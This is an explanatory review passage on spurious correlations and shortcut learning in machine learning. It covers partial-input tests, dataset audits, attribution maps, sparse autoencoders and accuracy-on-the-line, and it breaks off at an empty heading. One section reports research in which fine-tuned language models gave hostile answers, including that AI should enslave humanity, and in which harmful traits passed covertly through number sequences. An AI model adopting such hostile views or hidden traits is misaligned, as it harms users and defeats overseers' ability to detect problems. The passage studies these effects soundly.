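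Most studies of machine learning in medical imaging do not test for shortcuts, and even careful trials often omit the information needed to find them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that only 7% of 41 randomised trials of machine learning reported details of performance errors. The field studies show that shortcuts occur in realistic systems and that internal tests can miss them, but nobody knows what share of deployed models has one.

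Performance at one external site doesn't reliably predict performance at the next either. Zech and colleagues cite work by Ting and colleagues on networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. The networks' AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. A developer who tested only at the best site would have expected far fewer errors than the networks made at the worst.

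## What can be learned from inspecting the training data

Tests at new sites require a finished model and data from those sites. Developers can inspect the training data before they have either. They can look for cues that predict the label and ask which of them would stop predicting it after deployment. A simple way to start is to hide part of the input.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

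In a partial-input test, researchers remove part of the input that the task should require, train a model on the rest, and check whether it still beats chance. They have used this test most on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that the hundred copies of BERT learned from MultiNLI. The first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. A model that sees only the hypothesis should be unable to choose between "implied", "contradicted" and "neither".

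*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) tested a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using words and pairs of adjacent words. On SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions, the classifier scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for that baseline.

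The cues came from the way paid workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same tricks. To contradict a premise, they wrote that "nobody" was there or that someone was sleeping. The word "cat" also signalled contradiction, probably because many of the original photographs showed dogs. To write a sentence that might or might not be true, workers added a reason or purpose. This made the sentences longer, and half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words had the label "neither". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an implied sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of implication.

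*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for systems that saw the whole input (80.6%). The largest relative gains were on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such cues in hypotheses written by language models too, so using models as writers does not solve the problem.

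A dataset can contain spurious correlations even if models score low on a partial-input test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. When the premise contained code word A, the label was "implied" if the hypothesis contained B, "contradicted" if it contained F and "neither" if it contained D. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer right from the code words alone, although a model that sees only one has to guess.

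Real data also contain such cues. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which cut errors by 15%. In one example, given only the word "camera" from the premise, the classifier labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. The most similar training pairs described children smiling at cameras.

### Whether the full model uses the cue

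A model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis might ignore the cues that a hypothesis-only model has to use. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took pairs that were likely to contain cues and rewrote the premises so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis has her riding it in a desert. The new premise put her on the ox in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to implication while the hypothesis stayed the same.

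After ordinary training on SNLI, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, labeled between 76% and 90% of the edited pairs correctly for five of the six possible changes of label. When the label changed from "neither" to "implied", it got only 42% right. The average is about 73%, well below its 91% on the ordinary test. The model was clearly using the premise, but the cues may still have influenced its answers somewhat.

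Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues automated the check in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). They replaced each premise with one from a random pair, so the two sentences were almost always unrelated. A model that had answered "implied" or "contradicted" should then change its answer. For reading comprehension, they replaced the passage that a question was about.

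| Training data | Lead of partial-input models over the most common label | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, a small inference dataset | Up to 10.5 points | 97–100% |
| MultiNLI | 20–30 points | 47–82% |
| Three reading-comprehension datasets | 32–71 points | Above 95% |

The reading-comprehension datasets had the strongest partial-input cues, yet models trained on them nearly always changed their answers after the swap. Models trained on MultiNLI often did not. A strong cue in the data was therefore a poor guide to the full model's behavior, but a weak cue was fairly reassuring, since models mostly changed their answers where the lead was under 10 points. Held-out accuracy was no better a guide. When the researchers added swapped pairs to the training data of the language model T5-large, the share of answers that changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy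 stayed at 89.3%.

The swap can miss shortcuts. A model that answers "implied" whenever two sentences share most of their words would pass, because random sentences share few words, but it would fail on HANS. Editing a single cue is more precise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It moves one cue within the record of the work and leaves the error where it was, so if the model's answer changes, the cue must be the reason.

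### Whether every telltale word is spurious

Someone has to decide which of the correlations in a dataset are spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks meant to test language understanding, all correlations between a single word and a label are. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and so would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature x_i gives any information about the label y. With two labels, this means

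P(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every x_i.

They also show why people rarely produce data like this. Suppose that a writer starts with balanced examples but discards a share r of those in which "amazing" appears in a negative review. For every positive review with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive reviews among those with the word is

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 10%, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change the share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

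To find such words, Gardner and colleagues compared each word's share of a label, p, with the share p0 expected by chance:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n),

where n is the number of times the word appears. SNLI has three labels, so p0 is one third. It also has about 28,000 different words, so the researchers set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms, which works out at a z of roughly 5. A word that appears 100 times must then have the same label about 57% of the time to count as suspicious, but for a word that appears 10,000 times, about 36% is enough.

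Many words in SNLI exceeded the threshold. The two with the highest z for the label "neither" were "for" and "to", which earlier searches for extreme correlations would have missed. To check whether trained models had learned these weaker correlations, the researchers fed them single words. On SNLI, words with a high z raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z. This is only weak evidence about normal use, because a single word is not a normal input. Elazar and colleagues object for this reason to giving partial inputs to models trained on full ones.

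If every such correlation is spurious, the obvious response is to balance them all away. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use a tiny dataset to show why that would not work:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Suppose a dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "not good" and "very bad" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data are balanced by word. A model could still memorise the four pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and then mislabel "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require adding a negative "very good", a positive "very bad" and the equivalents for the other two pairs. The model would then have nothing to learn from the data. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length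 of the longest text removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether partial balancing could remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

They also doubt that anyone should want to find it. Much of what we understand from language depends on defaults. Without further context, we take a question about the president of the United States to mean the current one, though the answer would differ in a text set in 2019. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would have no such defaults.

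Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlation is the wrong criterion. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" are both correlated with positive restaurant reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. Some reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one who uses "amazing" as an insult. The correlation with "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail elsewhere, but a table of word counts would not distinguish the two. A word can also matter without being correlated with either label. In the four-line dataset, "not" is equally common with both labels, yet it reverses the meaning of "good". Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

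The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for someone who just wants to sort film reviews, but they object to treating the resulting score as evidence that a machine understands language. Predicting performance requires knowing whether the correlation will hold where the model is used, and Eisenstein seems right that the data can't show this.

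### Ranking the risks: Data AUDIT and G-AUDIT

Medical datasets often record how and where each example was collected. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that uses these records to rank possible shortcuts. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the clinic, the method measures how much information it provides about the label and how easily a network can detect it from the input.

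The first of these quantities is the attribute's utility. It is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, which is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing A:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The method then rescales the result so that 0 means no relationship beyond chance and 1 means a perfect one. In the two-hospital example, half the patients are ill, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.72 bits, which gives the hospital a utility of 0.28. If both hospitals had the same disease rate, its utility would be zero.

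An attribute with high utility is harmless if a network cannot detect it in the input. To measure detectability, the researchers divide the data into parts, train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until they have a prediction for every example, then calculate the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

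A network might also guess the attribute from the disease. If most melanoma pictures came from one clinic, a network that recognised melanoma could often identify the clinic without detecting anything about its camera. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this by assigning unchanged pictures of skin lesions a made-up value that was correlated with malignancy. Networks predicted this value well above chance, but its apparent detectability disappeared once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis. G-AUDIT controls for the diagnosis by training separate networks on benign and malignant cases. It skips this step if the input determines the label, as when annotators label a text after reading it, because controlling for the label could then create a false association.

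Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, after excluding pictures with missing attributes. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
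| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions rank as the greatest risks, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from. The networks could detect the original dimensions even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same size. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility, so a model could not use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis in these data. A model's accuracy could still differ between skin colours.

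For a simple yes-or-no mark and evenly split labels, a utility of only 0.05 means that the mark agrees with the label about 63% of the time. To estimate how much performance could drop at a given utility, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial attribute that a network could always detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. They began with a watermark that matched the label perfectly, then weakened the match by reversing the watermark in randomly chosen pictures. At each level of utility, they trained a diagnostic model and tested it on pictures with the usual relationship and on pictures where the watermark always indicated the wrong label. When the watermark's utility equaled that of the year and the image dimensions, the AUC was about 0.2 lower on the second set.

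This figure is an approximate worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than a watermark and a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the relationship completely. The ranking has some experimental support. Pavlak and colleagues added artefacts to images in 36 combinations of type and strength of correlation, and their method detected 32. The other four all used light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses.

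Among that dataset's real attributes, the source of the pictures posed the greatest risk. Drenkow and colleagues found similar problems outside imaging. In intensive-care records, for example, a missing temperature reading was easy to detect because the records had a negative number in its place.

G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes that someone recorded. It could have revealed the arrows on the COVID-19 films only if a column in the dataset listed them. Because G-AUDIT scores each attribute separately, it would also miss a pair of cues that predict the label only together, like the code words. A mark on three of 60,000 images would have a utility near zero, even though that can be enough to influence a network. The ranking also doesn't show which attributes are spurious. In the two-hospital example, a shadow on the lungs has the same utility as the hospital, 0.28, and only someone who knows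 what pneumonia looks like could say which one a model should use.

The audit measures a risk in the data, not the behaviour of a model. Two copies of a model trained on the same data with different random seeds can differ in how much they rely on a cue, but the audit result is the same for both. Automatic methods can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compares twelve ways of searching for shortcuts in the numerical summaries that networks make of their inputs. Three of the twelve raised alarms on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but this rule would miss a weak signal that only five methods detected.

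### Fine-tuning data and the behaviour of language models

Several experiments from 2025 tested whether someone who inspects fine-tuning data can foresee how a language model will behave afterwards. Shortcuts raise the same question, though these experiments did not involve shortcuts in the narrow sense, where a cue replaces a core feature in a labelled task.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as a reader of the data might expect, but it also gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no hostile or harmful answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept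 the code the same but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. A reader comparing the two datasets could easily see this difference but could not easily tell that it mattered. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, report that experts surveyed before publication had found the result highly unexpected.

Reading the data would have helped even less in the experiments that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies spread through numbers in the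 same way, and language models could not reliably find the hidden trait when asked to look for it in the data.

The effect generally disappeared if the two models had different starting weights. The same file of numbers could therefore change one model but not another, so inspecting the file alone could not have predicted the outcome. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, when two models start with the same weights, a small training step on one model's outputs moves the other towards it, whatever the outputs are about.

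Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, had more success because they used the model to read the data. They compared a model's internal activity when it was told to show a trait, such as flattery, and when it was told to avoid it. The average difference gives a direction v, the "persona vector" for that trait. To screen a dataset, they measured how far each training answer lies along this direction compared with the answer the model would have given by itself:

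score = average of [activity(training answer) − activity(own answer)] · v,

with v scaled to length 1. Datasets with higher scores produced models that showed more of the trait after fine-tuning. The score also worked on single examples from a large collection of real conversations. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones strengthened the trait even after another language model had removed the examples that visibly displayed it.

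This is evidence that developers can predict behaviour from training data, though only by also using the model that will learn from them. The method also requires someone to name the trait in advance, and a developer who had not thought of malice would have had no reason to look for it in a set of coding exercises. Chen and colleagues tested the method on two fairly small models for a few traits, chiefly malice, flattery and making things up.

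### Which forecasts the data support

Data inspection is more useful for predicting the mechanism of a model's failure than for predicting the other three things one might want to know. It gives developers a list of spurious features the model may rely on, which they can test on the trained model by covering a marker or swapping a premise.

Inspecting the training data can also help to identify which cases will fail. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and those it had not. The best of three models that saw both sentences was wrong on 6.6% of the first group and 27.3% of the second. Some of the second group may be harder or have doubtful labels, but a forecast of errors can be useful without explaining them. Dividing the pairs this way requires the correct labels, so it can show developers which kinds of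 pair to worry about but cannot flag a new, unlabelled pair.

Data inspection cannot rank models trained on the same data, because the audit is the same for all of them. It can give a rough worst case for accuracy at a new site, but it cannot forecast the average. In the two-hospital example, an audit would identify the marker as a risk, but the marker rule's accuracy at hospital C depends on what fraction of its patients are ill, which the films from A and B do not show.

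## What can be learned from inspecting the model

To learn what a particular model does, developers have to examine the model itself. Before training, they can study its architecture, the plan of its parts and connections, which limits the cues it can use. After training, they can trace which parts of an input affected an answer or try to interpret the model's internal activity.

### What the architecture foretells

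A model's architecture can prevent it from using some cues. The convolutional network in the star-and-moon experiment, for example, could not use position. BagNet, another convolutional network, examines a picture in small patches and cannot use the way distant parts fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which might show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. If it went by the patches alone, it would give the same answer twice and get no credit. BagNet scored near chance, which is one pair in 81 for random guessing among the nine categories.

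Knowing the architecture is much less useful for predicting the behaviour of networks that can combine distant parts of an image. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including two with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, and nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). On the anagrams, the one trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%, and the one trained to match pictures with text scored 77.8%. Their training differed in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap, but no one could have predicted it from the architecture and ImageNet score alone.

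Architecture can also make a weakness likely without making it certain. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two categories, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Three convolutional networks all favored texture, choosing the shape 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9% of the time.

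This percentage is a relative measure, so it can rise even if the network gets no better at recognising shapes. Suppose a network names the shape in 20 pictures and the texture in 80. If it then gets worse at textures and names the texture in only 20, while still naming the shape in 20, its shape score rises from 20% to 50%. Doshi and colleagues found that training on pictures with altered textures raised the relative score a great deal but had little or no effect on the anagram score. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture, so more data will not remove it.

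A 2026 study in *iScience* by Kato, He and colleagues tested more than 200 networks and found that many architectures are weak at recognising objects by shape. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became plain black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others showed many small copies of an object with no overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette could identify the object. The researchers also filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles or chain mail. Networks trained on both pictures and text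 were more like people overall, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

These results seem to conflict with those of Doshi and colleagues, whose best models came close to human scores, but an anagram is a painted picture with plenty of internal detail, while a silhouette has none. Silhouettes also look unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, and "ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" warns that this unfamiliarity could lower a network's score. The *iScience* result therefore supports a prediction better than it supports an explanation. It gives developers good reason to expect any of these networks to have trouble in fog or at dusk, when people rely on rough outlines, but it does not show whether a particular network has learned to diagnose pneumonia from a hospital's marker.

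### Confirming a suspected cue

Developers may inspect a trained model to confirm that it uses a cue they suspect, discover a cue nobody suspected, or show that no shortcut remains. They use the same tools for all three purposes, but the tools work much better for some than for others.

The most common tool is the attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's answer. In a linear model, the contribution is the weight multiplied by the input. In the earlier linear example, the cue had the same weight in the best and worst cases, but it supplied 10% of the output in the best case and 90% in the worst.

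A deep network has no such simple sum, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. One widely used method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output and works backwards. It divides the score of each unit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each supplied:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj] · R_j,

where a_i is the activity of unit i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and R is the relevance score. At the input layer, the scores form a heatmap over the picture. Other methods divide the credit differently, and Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, caution that maps can be imprecise or misleading and can change with a method's settings.

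A map that highlights a suspected cue is a reason to test that cue, but it does not measure how much the cue matters, as the bone X-rays with printed labels showed. Covering the cue tests it more directly, but the patch could itself change the model's answers. In the two-hospital example, an experimenter could check for this by covering a blank area of the same size on the same films. If only the patch over the marker changes the answers, the marker is the likely cause.

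A suspected cue need not appear in the same place in every picture, and an average over thousands of maps may blur it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, developed a method that keeps the maps separate. For Waterbirds, it would compare three models: the one under audit, one trained to recognise the background, and a reference model trained to recognise the birds on data where the background is roughly balanced. The method divides each picture into a grid and ranks the squares by their attribution scores, which gives one list of ranks per model. Call these lists u, v and w. It then measures

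shortcut alignment = corr(u − û, v − v̂),

where û and v̂ are the parts of u and v that a linear regression on w can predict. A high value means that the audited model and the background model emphasise the same squares even after allowing for what the reference model emphasises. The method records which squares produced the agreement and groups pictures with similar patterns.

Achara and colleagues applied this to five collections of images, including Waterbirds, chest X-rays and skin lesions. They found several distinct patterns within a single collection, with different error rates, which an auditor could use to pick out subsets of images that contained a large share of the model's errors. Covering or suppressing the regions tied to the real task lowered accuracy substantially. Suppressing the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions generally narrowed the gaps between subgroups.

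Despite the word "discovery" in its title, the method starts with a known attribute, because someone has to label the pictures by background before training the background model. It then finds where the attribute matters and for which pictures. Because it compares only locations, it cannot distinguish two models that emphasise the same part of a face for different reasons, one for the colour of the hair and the other for its length.

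### Discovering an unsuspected cue

The best-known discovery came from clustering attribution maps. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older type of image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a deep network trained on the same collection. They computed an attribution map for every horse picture, shrank the maps and had a program group similar ones, so they needed to look at only a few examples from each group. In one group, the maps highlighted the horse and rider, but in another they highlighted a line of text at the bottom of the picture.

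The text was a photo credit that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, apparently because they came from one photographer's website. When the researchers removed the credit from one of these pictures, the classifier no longer labelled it a horse, and when they pasted the credit onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled that a horse. The deep network had a similar score but relied on the horse itself.

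Clustering helped because nobody had to suspect photo credits in advance, but someone still had to look at the groups and recognise that the text was irrelevant. The cue was easy to find because it was visible, confined to one corner and present in many pictures. A pattern in only a handful of images would not form a noticeable group, and a difference in image compression would not appear as a bright spot on the map.

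In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how far explanations help in less favourable cases. They planted artefacts, such as a visible tag, a stripe and a blurred background, in pictures of dogs and in X-rays of hands and knees so that each artefact went with one label. They checked that the trained models relied on the artefacts, and trained normal models for comparison. Because they knew which models were defective, they could score an explanation as right or wrong, which is impossible with a natural shortcut.

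The researchers tested attribution maps, concept methods and training-point rankings. Concept methods measure how strongly a model's answer depends on an idea, such as stripes, that the user specifies with examples. Training-point rankings list the training examples that most influenced an answer. A user who knows about the artefact can choose pictures that contain it or specify it as a concept, but a user who doesn't will mostly look at ordinary pictures. The researchers therefore compared the explanations that defective and normal models produced for ordinary pictures. If the explanations look alike, they give the user no reason to suspect the defective model.

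The methods were ineffective when the user did not know the artefact, especially when it was hard to see, as with the blur. This is partly unavoidable, since a map of a picture without a tag can't highlight the tag. Attribution maps also falsely indicated that normal models depended on an artefact. A practitioner could therefore reject a sound model as well as approve a defective one. The experiment used planted artefacts and the methods of its time, so it does not rule out better tools, but it shows why the horse example is a poor guide to how often these methods succeed.

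Spurious correlations are even harder to find when a model learns without labels. Many developers start with a network that someone else trained to place similar pictures close together, then add a small classifier for their own task. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel et al., 2025) adapts attribution methods to show which features make such a network treat two pictures as similar. In a network pretrained on medical images, part of the similarity between chest X-rays came from text printed on both films. A classifier built on this network could rely on that text even if its own training labels were correct.

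Kauffmann and colleagues also examined programs that flag defective products by how much a picture differs from pictures of good ones. One program was sensitive to fine-grained noise, some of which came from the way software shrank the pictures. When the researchers removed the noise by switching to a better resizing method, the program missed more defects. An inspector would normally regard the new method as an improvement and might not think to retest the program. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to the learning methods themselves, so an audit limited to cues linked to labels could miss them.

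### Sparse autoencoders

Attribution maps show where a cue is but not always what it is. A newer approach tries to translate a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. At any layer, the activity is a list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite this list as a longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. A typical training objective is to minimise

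‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|f_i|,

where x is the original activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, f_i are the entries of the longer list and λ sets the penalty for using many of them. Researchers call these entries features. They look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "female pronouns".

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to remove a shortcut from a classifier. They had trained it on the internal activity of a small language model to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On biographies balanced for gender, the classifier was right only about 62% of the time.

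SHIFT first estimates which features most affect the classifier's answers. A person then reads examples for each of these features and decides whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT then switches off the irrelevant ones. This raised accuracy on the balanced biographies to about 89%. Retraining the classifier with those features switched off raised it to about 93%, as high as the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

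SHIFT needed no gender labels and no biographies of male nurses or female professors. It relied instead on a person who knew that pronouns do not determine whether someone is a nurse. Inspecting a model this way could, in principle, reveal a cue that nobody had suspected. But Marks and colleagues had set up the gender shortcut themselves, so the experiment was not a blind search. Pronouns are also much easier to recognise as irrelevant than a faint pattern in a medical scan.

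Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) obtained less encouraging results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* On 113 datasets, they compared simple classifiers trained on a language model's raw activity with classifiers trained on autoencoder features. If the features isolate concepts, classifiers trained on them should cope better with scarce data, wrong labels or a distribution shift. These classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage, including under distribution shift. The features also seemed at first to help find spurious correlations, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods that used no autoencoder.

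The two studies measured different things. SHIFT relied on a person to reject features, while most of the comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues selected features automatically using the training data. If gender and profession always go together in those data, an automatic procedure has no basis for discarding gender, however clearly a feature represents it. Autoencoders may therefore be most useful for showing a person what a model has learned, though even for that purpose they have to outperform methods that require fewer resources.

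### Showing that no shortcut remains

One successful test can show that a model has a shortcut, but showing that it has none requires ruling out cues that nobody has named. How reassuring a clean audit is depends on how often the audit detects shortcuts that are present. Suppose that 50 of 100 models have a shortcut, and that an audit detects 60% of these and never raises a false alarm. It will pass 70 models, of which 20 (29%) have a shortcut. Nobody knows the detection rate for natural shortcuts. Researchers can measure a rate for planted artefacts, but only for the kinds they thought to plant.

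An auditor cannot clear a network by checking a single layer, because shortcuts are not confined to one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compared image networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data containing a spurious cue. Suppose a clean-trained network makes errors on 10% of clean test pictures and a cue-trained network on 40%. If retraining only the last layer of the cue-trained network on clean data lowers its error rate to 25%, that layer's use of the cue accounted for 15 of the 30 extra points. The other 15 come from the earlier layers, which supply the core features less well than those of the clean-trained network.

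In one study, researchers divided four architectures into six blocks each and trained different blocks on clean or altered data. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs watermarked with handwritten digits. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and the blocks' contributions did not generally add up to 100%, which suggests that the shortcut depends on interactions between blocks. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and later layers by losing core features.

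This qualifies the earlier finding that networks often encode core features they barely use, since some of that information can also be lost. Dataset and architecture together explained 87% of the variation in where fine-tuned networks encoded the cue, so a check designed for one network may examine the wrong layers of another. Tsoy and Konstantinov needed a clean version of each dataset to make these measurements, which a developer worried about an unknown cue would not have.

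Interpretations of internal features can be underspecified in the same way as models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation program with a unit that becomes active before the program chooses a masculine Spanish word. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the unit could represent either "doctor" or "male". The "doctor" reading would mean the program infers gender from profession, while the "male" reading might be harmless. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the two readings, but the original data contain none.

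Lee and colleagues also cite researchers who trained an autoencoder on a chat model's activity and found a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text. An auditor who cleared the model by watching that feature in conversations would have learned little about its behaviour on other text.

They argue that interpretation can count as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim must be open to refutation by a test, hold up across repeated runs and changed inputs, and help to identify failures before anyone observes them. Many current methods do not meet these requirements. Changing a feature may alter several behaviours at once or work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour.

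An auditor in the two-hospital example could meet these conditions for the marker. Before any test, the auditor would predict which films' diagnoses would change if A's marker were swapped for B's, and which would not. If the predictions failed, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. If they held on new films and with other ways of altering the marker, they would be good evidence of how this model uses it. But a model that ignored the marker could still recognise the hospital from the rest of the film, as the network in the pneumonia study could.

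## Forecasting performance elsewhere from test scores and unlabelled data

Developers can also forecast how a model will perform at a new site without looking for cues, by extrapolating from its test scores, its confidence or how often its predictions match those of other models. The impossibility results show that no method can work for every distribution shift, but on many standard benchmarks these forecasts come within one or two percentage points of the true accuracy.

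### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's score on a held-out test with its score on data from another source. In most comparisons, the models fell almost exactly on a line when one score was plotted against the other, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. Old methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as large neural networks. Where the researchers varied model size, training time or the amount of training data, models moved along the line but not off it.

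The pattern is clearest after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. The relationship is then

probit(accuracy elsewhere) = a · probit(held-out accuracy) + b.

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of that dataset, the line explained 99.5% of the variation (R² = 0.995). It explained 98.4% for satellite photographs taken years after the training ones, where accuracy was measured in the region with the worst results.

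For CIFAR-10.1, a later study estimated a as 0.842 and b as −0.216. With these values, a model that scores 90% on the held-out test should score about 81% on the new pictures, and one that scores 95% should score about 88%.

Fitting the line requires labelled data from the new source and a collection of models to test on it. Anyone who has that data can directly test the model they care about, so the line is more useful for the next model, whose accuracy they can estimate without another test. Developers who have no labels can still choose the model with the best held-out score if they assume that such a line exists and slopes upward.

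Miller and colleagues showed how a line can arise in a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points, and the new source moves the clouds in a random direction, changes the distance between their centres by a factor α and changes their spread by a factor γ. For linear models, the slope a is then close to α/γ. The proof requires the random direction to be independent of what the model has learned. This is reasonable for fog or a new camera, but not for a shortcut, which fails because the data change in the property that the model relies on.

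The paper also reports exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides where the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. The fit improved to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

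### Agreement instead of labels

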